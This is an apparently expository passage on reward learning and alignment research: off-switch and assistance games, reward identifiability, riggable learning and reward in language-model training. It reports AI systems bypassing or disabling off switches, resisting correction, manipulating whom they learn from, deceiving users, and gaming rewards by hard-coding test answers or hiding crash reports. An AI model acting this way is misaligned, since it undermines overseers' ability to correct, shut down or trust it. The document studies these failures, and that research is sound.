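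A robot that is unsure of the reward for crossing lava may still cross it. If it considers −10, 0 and 10 equally likely as the reward for crossing a square of lava, the average is 0, so a robot that maximizes expected reward will cross to save a step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot risk-averse, like the agent Cohen describes. It scores the square by the worst reward function in a plausible sample, which here gives −10. Because only differences between rewards matter, they also had to choose a reference point for "worst", and the average features of the training behavior worked best.

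The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps were 5 percent lava. The researchers counted the runs in which the robot touched lava. When the robots had a separate indicator for each kind of terrain, the one using inverse reward design avoided lava reliably, while the literal robot often touched it. In a harder version, the robots had no indicator for lava and received only 50 numbers describing each square. The robot using inverse reward design still entered lava less often than the literal robot. Both did worse when Alice had defined her rewards through a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and target, because it sometimes labeled lava as a target.

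A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it should ask the designer. The true reward function must also be among those the robot considers, at least approximately, and the researchers considered only weighted sums of features. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) compared inverse reward design with a method that can query the user. On standard planning problems, inverse reward design violated the user's expectations in almost all cases.

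### What happens when the learning is over

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of the off-switch game, where the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If there were another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. In the running example, suppose the robot could find out whether the action is good by studying the human, but doing so lowered the value of the result by c. Its expected value would be 6 − c, compared with 6 − 10e for deferring to a human who errs with probability e. If the human errs 5 percent of the time, studying is better when c is less than 0.5.

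The article *updated deference* develops this into an objection, Eliezer Yudkowsky's problem of fully updated deference. An AI that defers to people because they know something it doesn't can usually do better by learning it from them and then pursuing the goal without them. An AI that foresees this has a reason to avoid being switched off now, so that it is still running when it has finished learning.

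This would do no harm if what the AI learned were right, but people want an off switch for the case where it isn't. The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI whose designers mistakenly limited it to three theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When its makers rush to switch it off, it asks for their favorite color, hears "red" and fills the universe with red paperclips. The AI was uncertain about which theory was true, but all three were wrong, so no answer could have led it to the truth.

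Making the uncertainty impossible to resolve doesn't help. If people's behavior carried no information about the goal, the AI would have no reason to defer to them. Once the AI has collected all the evidence worth having, it acts on the average of the remaining theories about the goal, as does the agent that treats a gamble between 10 and −10 as an action worth 2.

Stuart Russell, who helped devise both games, replied in the blog post that an AI could become certain of something so wrong only if its starting beliefs gave the truth a probability of zero, which a designer should avoid. He added that if those beliefs exclude the truth but include a function only 0.1 percent different, people would still get at least 99.9 percent of the value, far more than they would achieve unaided. He also argued that "keep observing" is an action, so the AI would ask permission for it unless it was guaranteed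 to be harmless. Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops looking for evidence when more isn't worth gathering, which can happen well before it is certain. He expects any learning rule that people now know how to state to end up far from human values.

According to the blog post, the main question is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of what people want that can't be corrected. Broad starting beliefs make that less likely, but they aren't enough. The AI must also correctly understand how people's actions relate to their wishes, and different reward functions can fit the same actions. Russell's figure of 99.9 percent is safe only if the difference is measured by how much value is lost under full optimization. For example, Alice's reward function was right about every square on her maps, but the robot still drove into lava.

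*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that an assistance game allows for uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but assumes that the person has one. If people's preferences contain gaps, the AI could infer a precise preference where a person has none.

### A sign error

Carey (2017) shows in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* how an ordinary programming mistake can make a robot ignore a person's recommendation. The person's parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person and a safe one is worth 1. One robot in ten has a plus sign where the minus should be, so it calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ. This gives 2 or 54, both more than 1, so the robot takes the risky action whatever the person recommends.

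When θ is 1, the result is a loss of 50. This happens in 5 percent of cases, for an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the person can gain from all the others. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot rates shutting down at 0. It is uncertain about θ and updates correctly on everything the person does, but neither possible value of θ gives it a reason to stop. The theorems about deference don't apply to it, because they assume that the robot's beliefs about the person's reward are correct.

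If engineers instead hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown command, the person can recommend the safe action and shut down any robot that does otherwise. This policy has an average value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But the faulty robot can still avoid shutdown if it can find a route on which nobody can give the command. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes the working robots shut down too. If the reward exactly equals what the robot expects to lose by shutting down, it could still dismantle the switch for some trivial gain, such as reusing the parts.

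Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed a check in which the robot first follows orders and takes over only if its model predicts them well. Carey's counterexample is a robot whose software treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The robot passes the check because it predicts the person's choices perfectly, but it then always performs the bad action. Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should be a small module that engineers can verify separately, and that the robot should have a slight incentive to keep it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes a similar separation inside an assistance game. It adds a shutdown instruction to every option and requires preferences about outcomes and preferences about shutdown to be independent of each other.

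### When the machine knows something the person doesn't

Even a correctly programmed robot with a perfectly rational human may bypass its off switch. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show this with an assistant that has obtained some code to delete a person's files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which kind of code it has. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0:

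| Person's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person can't tell whether the code is legacy or modern. Running it on version 1.0 is worth −1 on average, so the person says no. Running it on version 2.0 is worth 2 on average, so the person says yes. Overall, this policy is worth (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The best policy is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and to ask only about modern code, so that asking tells the person the code is modern. This policy is worth (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75.

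Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can make every decision. When neither side does, giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three system versions, the assistant always asks when the person can see only the first digit of the version number. When the person can see the whole number, the assistant runs one kind of code without asking, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

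The assistant bypasses the switch for the person's benefit, so nothing has gone wrong by the game's standard. But someone watching couldn't distinguish this assistant from Carey's faulty robot, which also acts without permission because it expects a good result. Communication can remove the conflict. If the assistant could say "legacy" or "modern" before the person decided, always deferring would be worth (3 + 5) / 4 = 2, better than either policy. This works only if the assistant can convey everything relevant it knows. Garber and colleagues show that a channel too narrow for this can reduce deference, even though it never lowers the best achievable payoff.

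### Assistants that play the game

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only with a handful of possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, solved one approximately with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. An assistant in a version of the video game Minecraft helps someone build a house without seeing the plan. Their method trains a neural network to predict the person's actions and the rewards, then uses those predictions to search ahead. They first tested it with a simulated person:

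| Who is building | Person's actions | House completed | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 200 | 70.8% | – |
| With an assistant trained by proximal policy optimization | 203 | 71.6% | 0% |
| With AssistanceZero | 158 | 79.8% | 27% |

The assistant in the second row learned to do almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points. AssistanceZero also reduced the work of real players, who rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant. When it built the walls too tall and a player broke one of the extra blocks, it inferred the right height and removed the rest of them.

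The two readings apply to different stages of this system. During training, a program with access to the plan gave 1 point for each correct change and −1 for each wrong one, so the algorithm learned from an accurate signal. When the assistant helps a new player, it receives no points and has to infer the plan. This works because a program can compare a house with a plan, but it is much harder to write one that compares someone's life with what they want.

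*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an assistant that sees the reward after each round but never the preference behind it. The assistant can learn from a reward of 0.7 how well its last action suited the person, but not what another action would have earned or what the person will want next. The paper gives the first efficient methods with a guarantee for repeated games of this kind. Over many rounds, the person and the assistant together earn on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless fast randomized algorithms exist for a famous class of hard problems, which most computer scientists doubt.

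The guarantee allows the person's preferences to change from round to round, but only on a schedule fixed before the game begins. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that if the preferences can change in response to earlier rounds, there are fundamental limits on how well any assistant can learn to help.

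## What counts as learning the reward

Researchers use "learning a reward" to mean three different things: predicting the reward numbers that will arrive, inferring the function that produces them, and inferring what the principal wants. A system can succeed at one of these and fail at the next.

### Predicting numbers, finding the function, knowing the wish

A system that predicts rewards succeeds if its forecasts are accurate. Suppose a robot carries coffee across a rough floor and spills half the cups. Its owner's reward function gives 10 for a full cup and 0 for a spill, so carrying coffee brings an average reward of 5. A robot that expects 5 predicts the reward correctly, but it may not know which result the owner rewards. A function that gives 0 for a full cup and 10 for a spill would produce the same average:

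| Reward function | Full cup | Spill | Average on a rough floor (half spill) | Average on a smooth floor (one in ten spills) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's | 10 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| The reverse | 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 |

A robot that recorded each reward together with its result could tell the two functions apart. Q-learning stores only one estimate for each action in each state, so it loses this information.

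A system that infers the reward function succeeds if it predicts the correct reward for outcomes it has never seen, including those in new environments. It may still fail to learn what the principal wants. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes supervisors who assign rewards based on false beliefs. If a supervisor gives a point to every answer that convinces them, a system could learn to predict the score of any answer, true or false, without learning that the supervisor wants true answers.

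To know what the principal wants, a system has to be right even about cases the principal would misjudge or never see. Records of past rewards can't confirm that it is right about those cases, because they contain only the judgments the principal made. The system also needs an assumption about how those judgments relate to what the principal wants.

### What unlimited data leave open

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell recognized in 2000 that inverse reinforcement learning is ambiguous, because many reward functions fit the same behavior. For example, a function that gives 0 for everything makes every policy optimal, so it fits whatever an expert does. They chose the function under which the expert's policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin, but the expert's own reward function may be different.

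A reward function is partially identifiable if the data rule out some candidates but leave more than one. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what several kinds of data leave open even in unlimited quantities. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would produce, and g(R) what the designer wants to compute from it, such as the best policy. If R* is the true function, the ambiguity does no harm as long as, for every candidate R′,

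f(R′) = f(R*) implies g(R′) = g(R*)

The table gives some of their results for a single, known environment.

| Data | Changes to the reward function that the data can't reveal |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Actions of an expert who errs more often when errors cost less | Potential-based shaping, and moving reward between the possible results of an action |
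| Noisy comparisons of short stretches of behavior | Only changes to rewards for impossible events |
| Error-free comparisons of the same stretches | Rescaling and, in some environments, any change that keeps single rewards in the same order and zero at zero |

Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones. In the usual model of noise, a person picks the better of two options 73 percent of the time if it is better by 1, and 88 percent of the time if it is better by 2. The error rate therefore shows how large the difference is, whereas a person who never errs reveals only the order. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example in which the order isn't enough to determine the best choice. A gamble gives a reward of either x or −10 with equal probability, and a safe option gives 0. Error-free comparisons of the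 three results are the same whether x is 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth −0.5 on average if x is 9 and 0.5 if x is 11, so it is better than the safe option only when x is 11.

Apart from error-free comparisons, most kinds of data are enough to find the best policy in the environment they came from. Using the learned function in another environment is riskier. In the coffee example, suppose the robot's candidate function gives x for a full cup and 10 − x for a spill. The average on the rough floor is 5 for every x, but on the smooth floor it is 0.9x + 0.1(10 − x) = 0.8x + 1, which can be any number. Skalse and colleagues prove this in general for rewards that depend on an action's result. If the data determine at most the long-run value of each action, and an action's results have different probabilities in the new environment, its average reward there under the learned function could be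 any number. Data from several environments can reduce the ambiguity.

### Wanting to win or failing to lose

These results assume that the learner knows how the person turns wishes into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. The learner knows the person's policy π perfectly and has to find the pair (p, R) that produced it, so that p(R) = π.

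For every planner p there is an opposite planner, −p, which treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

Suppose a chess player usually plays strong moves but blunders when short of time. One explanation is that she wants to win and plans well except under time pressure. Another is that she wants to lose but plans so badly that she usually chooses winning moves, and time pressure sometimes makes her play the losing moves she wanted. Both explanations predict every move she makes, and they also agree about other situations, so watching her there doesn't show which is right.

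Most people would reject the second account as far-fetched. A learner could try to do the same by applying Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, with simplicity measured by the length of the shortest program that produces the explanation. But a program that searches for the best move is about as long as one that searches for the worst, and reversing the sign of a reward function adds very little. Armstrong and Mindermann show that some absurd explanations are also close to the shortest possible:

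- The player wants nothing, and her planner produces π whatever the reward function is.
- The player wants only to make the moves that π prescribes, and does so perfectly.

Both absurd explanations require little more than a description of the person's policy, π. A believable explanation also has to specify which of her actions were mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. An explanation of their behavior would have to separate the effect of the digits from that of their tastes, for every product and every person. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the believable explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones, so choosing the simplest explanation would favor the wrong answer.

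Critics reply that this last step has been argued for but not proved. A model of someone's real wishes and planning might be the shortest way to generate their behavior, however long it is. Critics also say the same reasoning would count against physics. A "law" that merely lists every event fits all the observations, yet simplicity helps physicists find better laws. A defender can answer that the learner has already done the equivalent of physics, because it predicts the person perfectly, but it still has to decide which part of its explanation to treat as the person's goal.

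The critics' reply weakens the case for the explanation that the player wants nothing. It is much less effective against the reversed pair, because that pair contains the same detailed model of the player with two signs changed.

Armstrong and Mindermann's solution is to add assumptions. People constantly judge what others want and when they are making mistakes, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", which they could not have learned from observation alone. Assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want would rule out the explanation that the player wants to lose, but it wouldn't show whether someone who eats sweets every night enjoys them or lacks willpower. That person's answer would be one more piece of behavior to explain, so asking helps only if the learner assumes that people answer such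 questions fairly accurately.

### What a comparison reports

A common way to learn a reward function is to show people two short clips of behavior, ask which they prefer, and fit a function to their choices. The learner has to assume something about what a choice reports. In the standard model, people compare the sums of the rewards in the two clips:

P(first clip preferred) = logistic(sum of rewards in first − sum of rewards in second)

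Here logistic(x) is 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns a difference of 0 into a probability of one half.

Knox and colleagues doubt that people choose this way. Suppose an agent gets −1 for every step until it reaches a goal. In one clip it takes two steps toward the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both sums are −2, so the standard model predicts that people will choose at random. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead compare regret, meaning how far the behavior falls short of the best available. If V*(s) is the value of state s under the best policy, and chance plays no part in the results, then

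regret = V*(start) − [sum of rewards + V*(end)]

The clip with steps toward the goal has a regret of 0. The other has a regret of 4, because the agent wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. The regret model therefore predicts that people will prefer the first clip about 98 percent of the time.

Henrik Marklund and Benjamin Van Roy proposed a third model in 2024, in which people compare the expected value of each clip, the sum of its rewards plus V*(end). If the clips start in the same state, this gives the same prediction as regret. If they start in different states, it may not. Suppose one clip shows a chess player finding the best defense in a position worth −0.8, and the other shows a player blundering from a position worth 0.9 to one worth 0.5:

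| Clip | Sum of rewards | Regret | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best defense in a bad position | 0 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Blunder in a good position | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Clip the model favors | Neither | The defense | The blunder |

Someone judging skill would probably prefer the defense, while someone asked which game they would rather take over would prefer the blunder. So the wording of the question may affect which model is right.

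Knox and colleagues tested their regret model on choices by online workers. In their delivery game, an agent gets a small negative reward for most moves, 50 for reaching its destination and −50 for running into a sheep. Regret predicted the workers' choices better than sums of rewards did, and the reward functions learned with the regret model tended to produce better policies. The model assumes that people can recognize the best behavior when they see it, which is less likely in tasks they don't understand well.

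The standard model also has a mathematical weakness. Adding 2 to every reward raises the sums of two equally long clips by the same amount, so comparing the clips cannot reveal the change. But in the task with the goal, this change turns a reward of −1 per step into +1, and the agent will then avoid the goal forever.

### Mistaking value for reward

Even if people choose by regret, a learner that assumes they compare sums can do well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, show that this learner finds an approximation of the optimal advantage function,

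A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

where Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The advantage is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. An agent that treats these numbers as rewards can do no better than a total of 0, which it gets by taking the best action every time. The mistake therefore preserves the best policies, and it amounts to potential-based shaping with V* as the potential. This may explain why methods built on the standard model often work.

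Errors in the learned numbers can spoil the result. If the agent can walk back and forth between two squares and the learned number for each move is 0.1 instead of 0 or less, it earns 0.2 per round trip as long as it keeps walking. Knox and colleagues recommend choosing the action with the highest learned advantage in each state, without adding the numbers up.

If people choose by expected value, the same misreading can be disastrous. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she eats them for her health, a helpful assistant would look for healthier ice cream, but one that mistakes her means for an end would serve more vegetables.

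Their main example has three states. In the common state, an agent that tries to move on succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. It then reaches an instrumental goal, which has a reward of −1, and can either stay there or continue to the terminal goal, which has a large reward M. From the terminal goal it returns to the common state. The best policy always moves on, for an average reward of

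ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε)

With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, this is about 0.97 per step. The instrumental goal has a low reward but a high value, because the terminal goal comes next. Suppose the learned function is 95 percent reward and 5 percent value:

| State | True reward | Value compared with the common state | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 97.1 | 3.9 |
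| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.0 | 99.95 |

The learned function gives the agent 3.9 per step for staying at the instrumental goal and only about 1.02 per step for moving on, because an agent that moves on spends most of its time in the common state. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average. With these numbers, this happens whenever value makes up more than about 2 percent of the mixture. Marklund and colleagues prove that this also happens for any fixed percentage, however small, once M is large enough and ε small enough.

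They also prove that standard reward learning can produce this confusion in its most extreme form. If people compare single moves by expected value but the learner assumes they compare them by reward, the learned function equals the value function plus a constant.

Regret is safer because it depends on changes in value. An agent that walks in a circle gains value on some steps and loses as much on others, so its total reward is zero. If the reward is the value itself, the agent receives reward for every moment it spends near the goal.

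Researchers saw this in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to use a ladder to get a key. An agent trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues worry that a therapy program could get stuck in a similar way. Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder practice resisting a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. A program rewarded for each success might repeat one-minute exercises forever, since a cured patient would stop providing rewards. Even a person's wish for an agent to shut down could give it a reason to stay on, if the learned function rewarded steps toward shutting down.

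These two cases are hypothetical, and the theorem covers only the three-state example. The authors expect similar trouble wherever the best states are hard to revisit and an agent can stay in states that are valuable only as a means. One remedy is to learn reward and value as separate functions. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, notes that a learner can use the expected-value model to estimate both from people's choices.

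### Choosing whom to ask

So far the learner has taken its data as given. An agent that acts while it learns can also influence which data it gets. In their paper on the pitfalls of online learning, Armstrong and colleagues define a learning process by the probability it assigns to each reward function R after a complete history h. The process is uninfluenceable if it only discovers facts about the environment, μ:

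P(R | h) = sum over μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

The agent's actions can affect what it finds out about μ, but not which reward function is right for a given μ. A process is unriggable if the agent's policy doesn't change the average of the reward functions it can expect to end up with, as under conservation of expected ethics, and riggable otherwise. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be open to manipulation, as with the chess agent that reversed its reward before a coin flip.

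Their main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. A banker's career is worth 10 by the banker reward function, and a doctor's career is worth only 1 by the doctor reward function. The kind of process depends on what the child knows about the parents:

| What the parents would say | Kind of process | Effect of choosing a parent |
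|---|---|---|
| The same thing, with both careers equally likely | Uninfluenceable | None, since either parent reveals the same fact |
| Independent answers, with both careers equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable | Decides the career if the parents disagree, but the child can't predict which way |
| The mother "banker", the father "doctor" | Riggable | Decides the career, as the child can foresee |

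In the riggable case, the child asks the mother in order to get the easier goal. Now suppose that asking her costs 1 point whichever career is right:

| Whom the child asks | Worth by the banker function | Worth by the doctor function | Function the child ends up with | Child's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 point under both reward functions, but the child still asks the mother. It scores each plan by the function the plan will lead it to adopt, so it compares 9 with 1 and accepts a guaranteed loss. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never makes such a sacrifice. For every riggable process, some relabeling of the reward functions would lead the agent to make one.

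They also trained agents on a small grid with money, a stethoscope and two parents, where each step reduced the reward by 0.1. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the agent asked her before taking the money and earned 9.5, although it would have earned 9.9 by going straight to the money. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent avoided them and took the money, for the same reason as the agent in the cake example avoided asking. It earned −0.1 under the doctor function, which was the correct one.

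Armstrong and colleagues propose a remedy that resembles the counterfactual agent in the grid of rocks and diamonds. Under this remedy, the right career is whatever the mother would say if the agent went straight to her, so an agent that already knows her answer doesn't need to ask. But they concede that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to decide a great deal in advance.

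### Learning first or learning while acting

Another remedy is to finish the learning before the agent acts. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes a naive plan of this kind for making AI safe. Researchers would collect a vast record of human behavior, such as the internet, infer a reward function for human values from it, and train an AI to maximize that function.

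Van Roy compares an agent that doesn't keep learning to the genie that gave King Midas his golden touch without asking whether the wish included food.

In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Rohin Shah and colleagues argue for assistance games, in which a single policy both learns and acts. Suppose a robot has to cook dinner before its owner comes home and doesn't know whether she wants tomato or mushroom sauce. The right sauce is worth 10 to her and the wrong one 2, and starting to cook only after she arrives lowers the value by 3. If each sauce is equally likely, a robot that fixes its reward function in advance can only guess, which is worth 6 on average. A robot that waits, asks and then cooks gets 7. One that plans for the answer it will receive can chop the onions and boil the pasta first, then ask about the sauce, and get nearly 10.

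The office-supplies example showed that people can have a reason to teach in these games even if teaching isn't a separate objective. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments by Woodward and colleagues in which neural networks playing an assistance game learned to share information, seek it and answer questions.

Learning while acting doesn't have to be riggable. In an assistance game, the person's wishes are set at random before the robot acts, so the robot can only discover them. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that training on human feedback creates an incentive to deceive people, and that assistance games remove it. Both advantages depend on an accurate model of the person, because a robot that treats her words as decisive may, like the value learner described earlier, gain by controlling them. Interacting with her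 doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem either.

Training a neural network searches for a program that scores well, and that program then does the reasoning. Even if the designers set up the training as an assistance game, the program might not track its uncertainty about what people want.

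## Reward in the training of current models

Training a language model usually has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word of text that people have written. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model with rewards for its answers to questions and its work on tasks.

### Where the rewards come from

The reward usually comes from a model of human ratings, an automatic check or a measured outcome. The table shows how each might score an assistant that writes code.

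| Source | How it scores the code | How bad code could score well |
|---|---|---|
| Model of human ratings | A second network, trained on people's comparisons, predicts how much they would like it | A persuasive explanation hides a mistake |
| Automatic check | A program runs the code on a set of tests | The code contains the expected answers to those tests and nothing else |
| Measured outcome | The company counts crashes after installing it | The code stops crashes from reaching the counter |

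Developers train models to predict human ratings, using comparisons like those in the previous section. Automatic checks, also called verifiable rewards, work where a program can check whether an answer is right, as in mathematics and programming. Developers also have models judge each other's work or their own.

According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, to score well, current systems routinely write the answers to tests into their code, train on test data and play down problems.

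### Rewards grounded in the environment

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton argue for relying more on measured outcomes. They object that a person who rates a plan by reading it can reward only what already looks good to them, so an agent trained on those ratings won't discover a better plan whose merits the rater can't see. They want "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences of an action. For example, a person's report that a cake tastes good after eating it is a grounded reward, but a rating of the recipe isn't.

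The user would still choose the goal. If someone asks for help getting fitter, a network could turn the request into a reward based on resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and adjust how much each measurement counts when the user is dissatisfied. A little human feedback would then guide a lot of learning from measurements.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, replied in 2025 that this plan leaves the main alignment problem unsolved. A capable agent could raise its reward by falsifying the heart-rate data, or by deceiving or pressuring the user into reporting satisfaction. Silver and Sutton expect people to notice a bad reward and correct it gradually. Byrnes argues that an agent pursuing its current reward would have a reason to hide what it was doing or to resist the correction.

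The post *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming* extends this worry to any reward that depends only on an agent's outward behavior and its results. One commenter objects that secretly seeking power would bring reward only if its benefits came within the period that training covers, which is currently short. The commenter accepts that training for short-term goals might accidentally produce long-term ones, but thinks this shows only that scheming might happen, not that the approach is doomed. Byrnes worries most about systems that aren't language models. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2026) describes a different and more powerful learning algorithm, like the one he believes underlies human intelligence.

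Grounded rewards help when a rater doesn't know the consequences, but someone still has to choose which consequences count and how much. Suppose one fitness plan adds 30 minutes of sleep and lowers the user's resting heart rate by 2 beats a minute, while another leaves sleep unchanged and lowers the heart rate by 6. If the designer treats 10 minutes of sleep as equal to one beat, the plans score 5 and 6. If 5 minutes equal one beat, they score 8 and 6. The measurements are the same in both cases, so the designer's preference decides which plan scores higher.

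Even automatic checks involve such choices. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compares three rewards for agents that use a search tool to answer questions. The first gives credit only for an exact match with the reference answer. The second uses F1, a measure of shared words, and the third combines F1 with credit for the right format. If the reference answer is "Marie Curie" and the agent writes "physicist Marie Curie", an exact match gives 0. F1 gives 0.8, because two of the agent's three words are in the reference and neither reference word is missing.

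The choice of reward affected how the agents worked and how well they did. Agents trained on either F1 reward came to make fewer searches and write shorter responses, while those trained on exact matches kept searching more. The researchers then judged all the agents by exact matches on new questions. The agents trained on exact matches did not score highest in any of the three training runs. Those trained on F1 with a format bonus did best in two runs. In the third and longest run, the agents trained on F1 alone reached the highest score, 0.352, compared with 0.092 before training. As with the delivery robot and the stairs, the reward that trains an agent best may differ from the standard its designer cares about.

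### Reward as reinforcement

The signal reading treats reward as the agent's goal, and the preference reading treats it as a statement of the principal's goal. In 2022 the researcher Alex Turner proposed a third reading, in which reward is whatever changes a model during training. A high reward makes the behavior that led to it more likely, but the trained model need not have reward as its goal, and the reward need not measure how good anything is.

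Turner had in mind policy-gradient methods, which include proximal policy optimization. In a simple version, the network gives each option a strength, and stronger options are more likely. On average, one update changes an option's strength by

learning rate × probability of the option × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts a can in the bin. The robot might do this because its network responds to cans and bins, or because it predicts that doing so will bring a reward. With a learning rate of 1, the changes are:

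| What the robot does | Probability | Reward | Change in strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bins the can, guided by cans and bins | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.18 |
| Bins the can, guided by predicted reward | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.03 |
| Leaves the can | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 × (0 − 0.7) = −0.21 |

The reward strengthens both motives for binning the can, and it strengthens the more common one faster. Turner expects an agent early in training to respond mostly to the things around it, so reward will mostly strengthen that tendency.

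If the robot cares about binned cans and later learns what the button does, it can predict that pressing the button would train it to do so again and to neglect the cans. It therefore has a reason to leave the button alone, whereas a reward maximizer would seize it. Turner thinks this is also why most people don't wirehead: they already care about other things, and they can see that wireheading would make them stop.

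Defenders of the signal reading can reply that training selects for high reward, so it should eventually produce agents that seek it. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If every bin in training is red, training also selects for approaching red objects. Evolution selected for reproductive success, yet most people don't make that their goal. Some theorems guarantee that certain algorithms find the policy with the highest reward, but they require the agent to try every action in every situation, which would soon destroy a robot in the real world.

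The table also illustrates why Turner denies that reward is a utility function. When the average reward is 0.7, a reward of 1 strengthens a behavior. Once the robot always bins the can, the average is 1 and the same reward has no effect, though the result is just as good. Turner's argument about what reward does to a network is convincing. A designer can still use a reward function to state preferences, but the trained model may not share them.

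### Whether a model can maximize reward without trying to

In the Hear This Idea interview, the host put Turner's objection to Michael Cohen, whose magic box argument assumed an agent that forms hypotheses about its reward. The host compared training to breeding from whichever of ten dogs does a task best, where none of the dogs needs to know about the selection, let alone want to be selected.

Cohen doubts that an agent could get far more reward than any person "without trying". He also thinks the disagreement is partly about words. Where Turner might say that a chess program wants to win, Cohen would say it believes that reward comes from winning, and he would expect the same behavior. He prefers his own description because it draws attention to the strong initial bias that such a belief requires.

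In an example from the interview, an agent is trained with a star that is always on the right side of the screen, and it gets reward for reaching the star. When the star moves to the left, the agent might still go right. Cohen regards this as a failure to keep two hypotheses open, that reward comes from reaching the star and that it comes from going right. A better agent would try one, see whether it got reward, and change its behavior if it didn't. He expects agents that can't do this to be less capable.

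Evolution doesn't reassure him, because it is slow and can test a disposition only in real lives. Sperm banks, for example, are too recent for evolution to have adapted people to them. A learning algorithm with a model of the world could train an agent on imagined situations, including ones where an old habit no longer brings reward. It could therefore remove habits that evolution would leave in place.

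This reply is strongest for agents that continue to observe their reward after training, or that practice on many cases in which doing the task well doesn't earn the most reward. Many language models do neither when people use them. The argument about trying also doesn't establish what the agent is trying to do. A chess program that tries as hard as possible to win gets as much reward as one that tries to get reward, as long as nobody tampers with the score.

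Selection can work against behavior that maximizes average reward. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) applies an evolutionary model by Brennan and Lo to copies of an AI agent that all follow the same policy. In a simple version, each copy either finishes a task or gives priority to something else, such as a user's privacy. Suppose users reward finishing the task in 80 percent of rounds and protecting privacy in the rest. All the copies face the same round, after which users discard those that chose incorrectly and duplicate those that chose correctly.

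If all the copies always finish the task, their average reward is as high as it can be, but the first round that favors privacy eliminates them. If a fraction f of them finish the task, their long-run growth depends on

0.8 × log(f) + 0.2 × log(1 − f)

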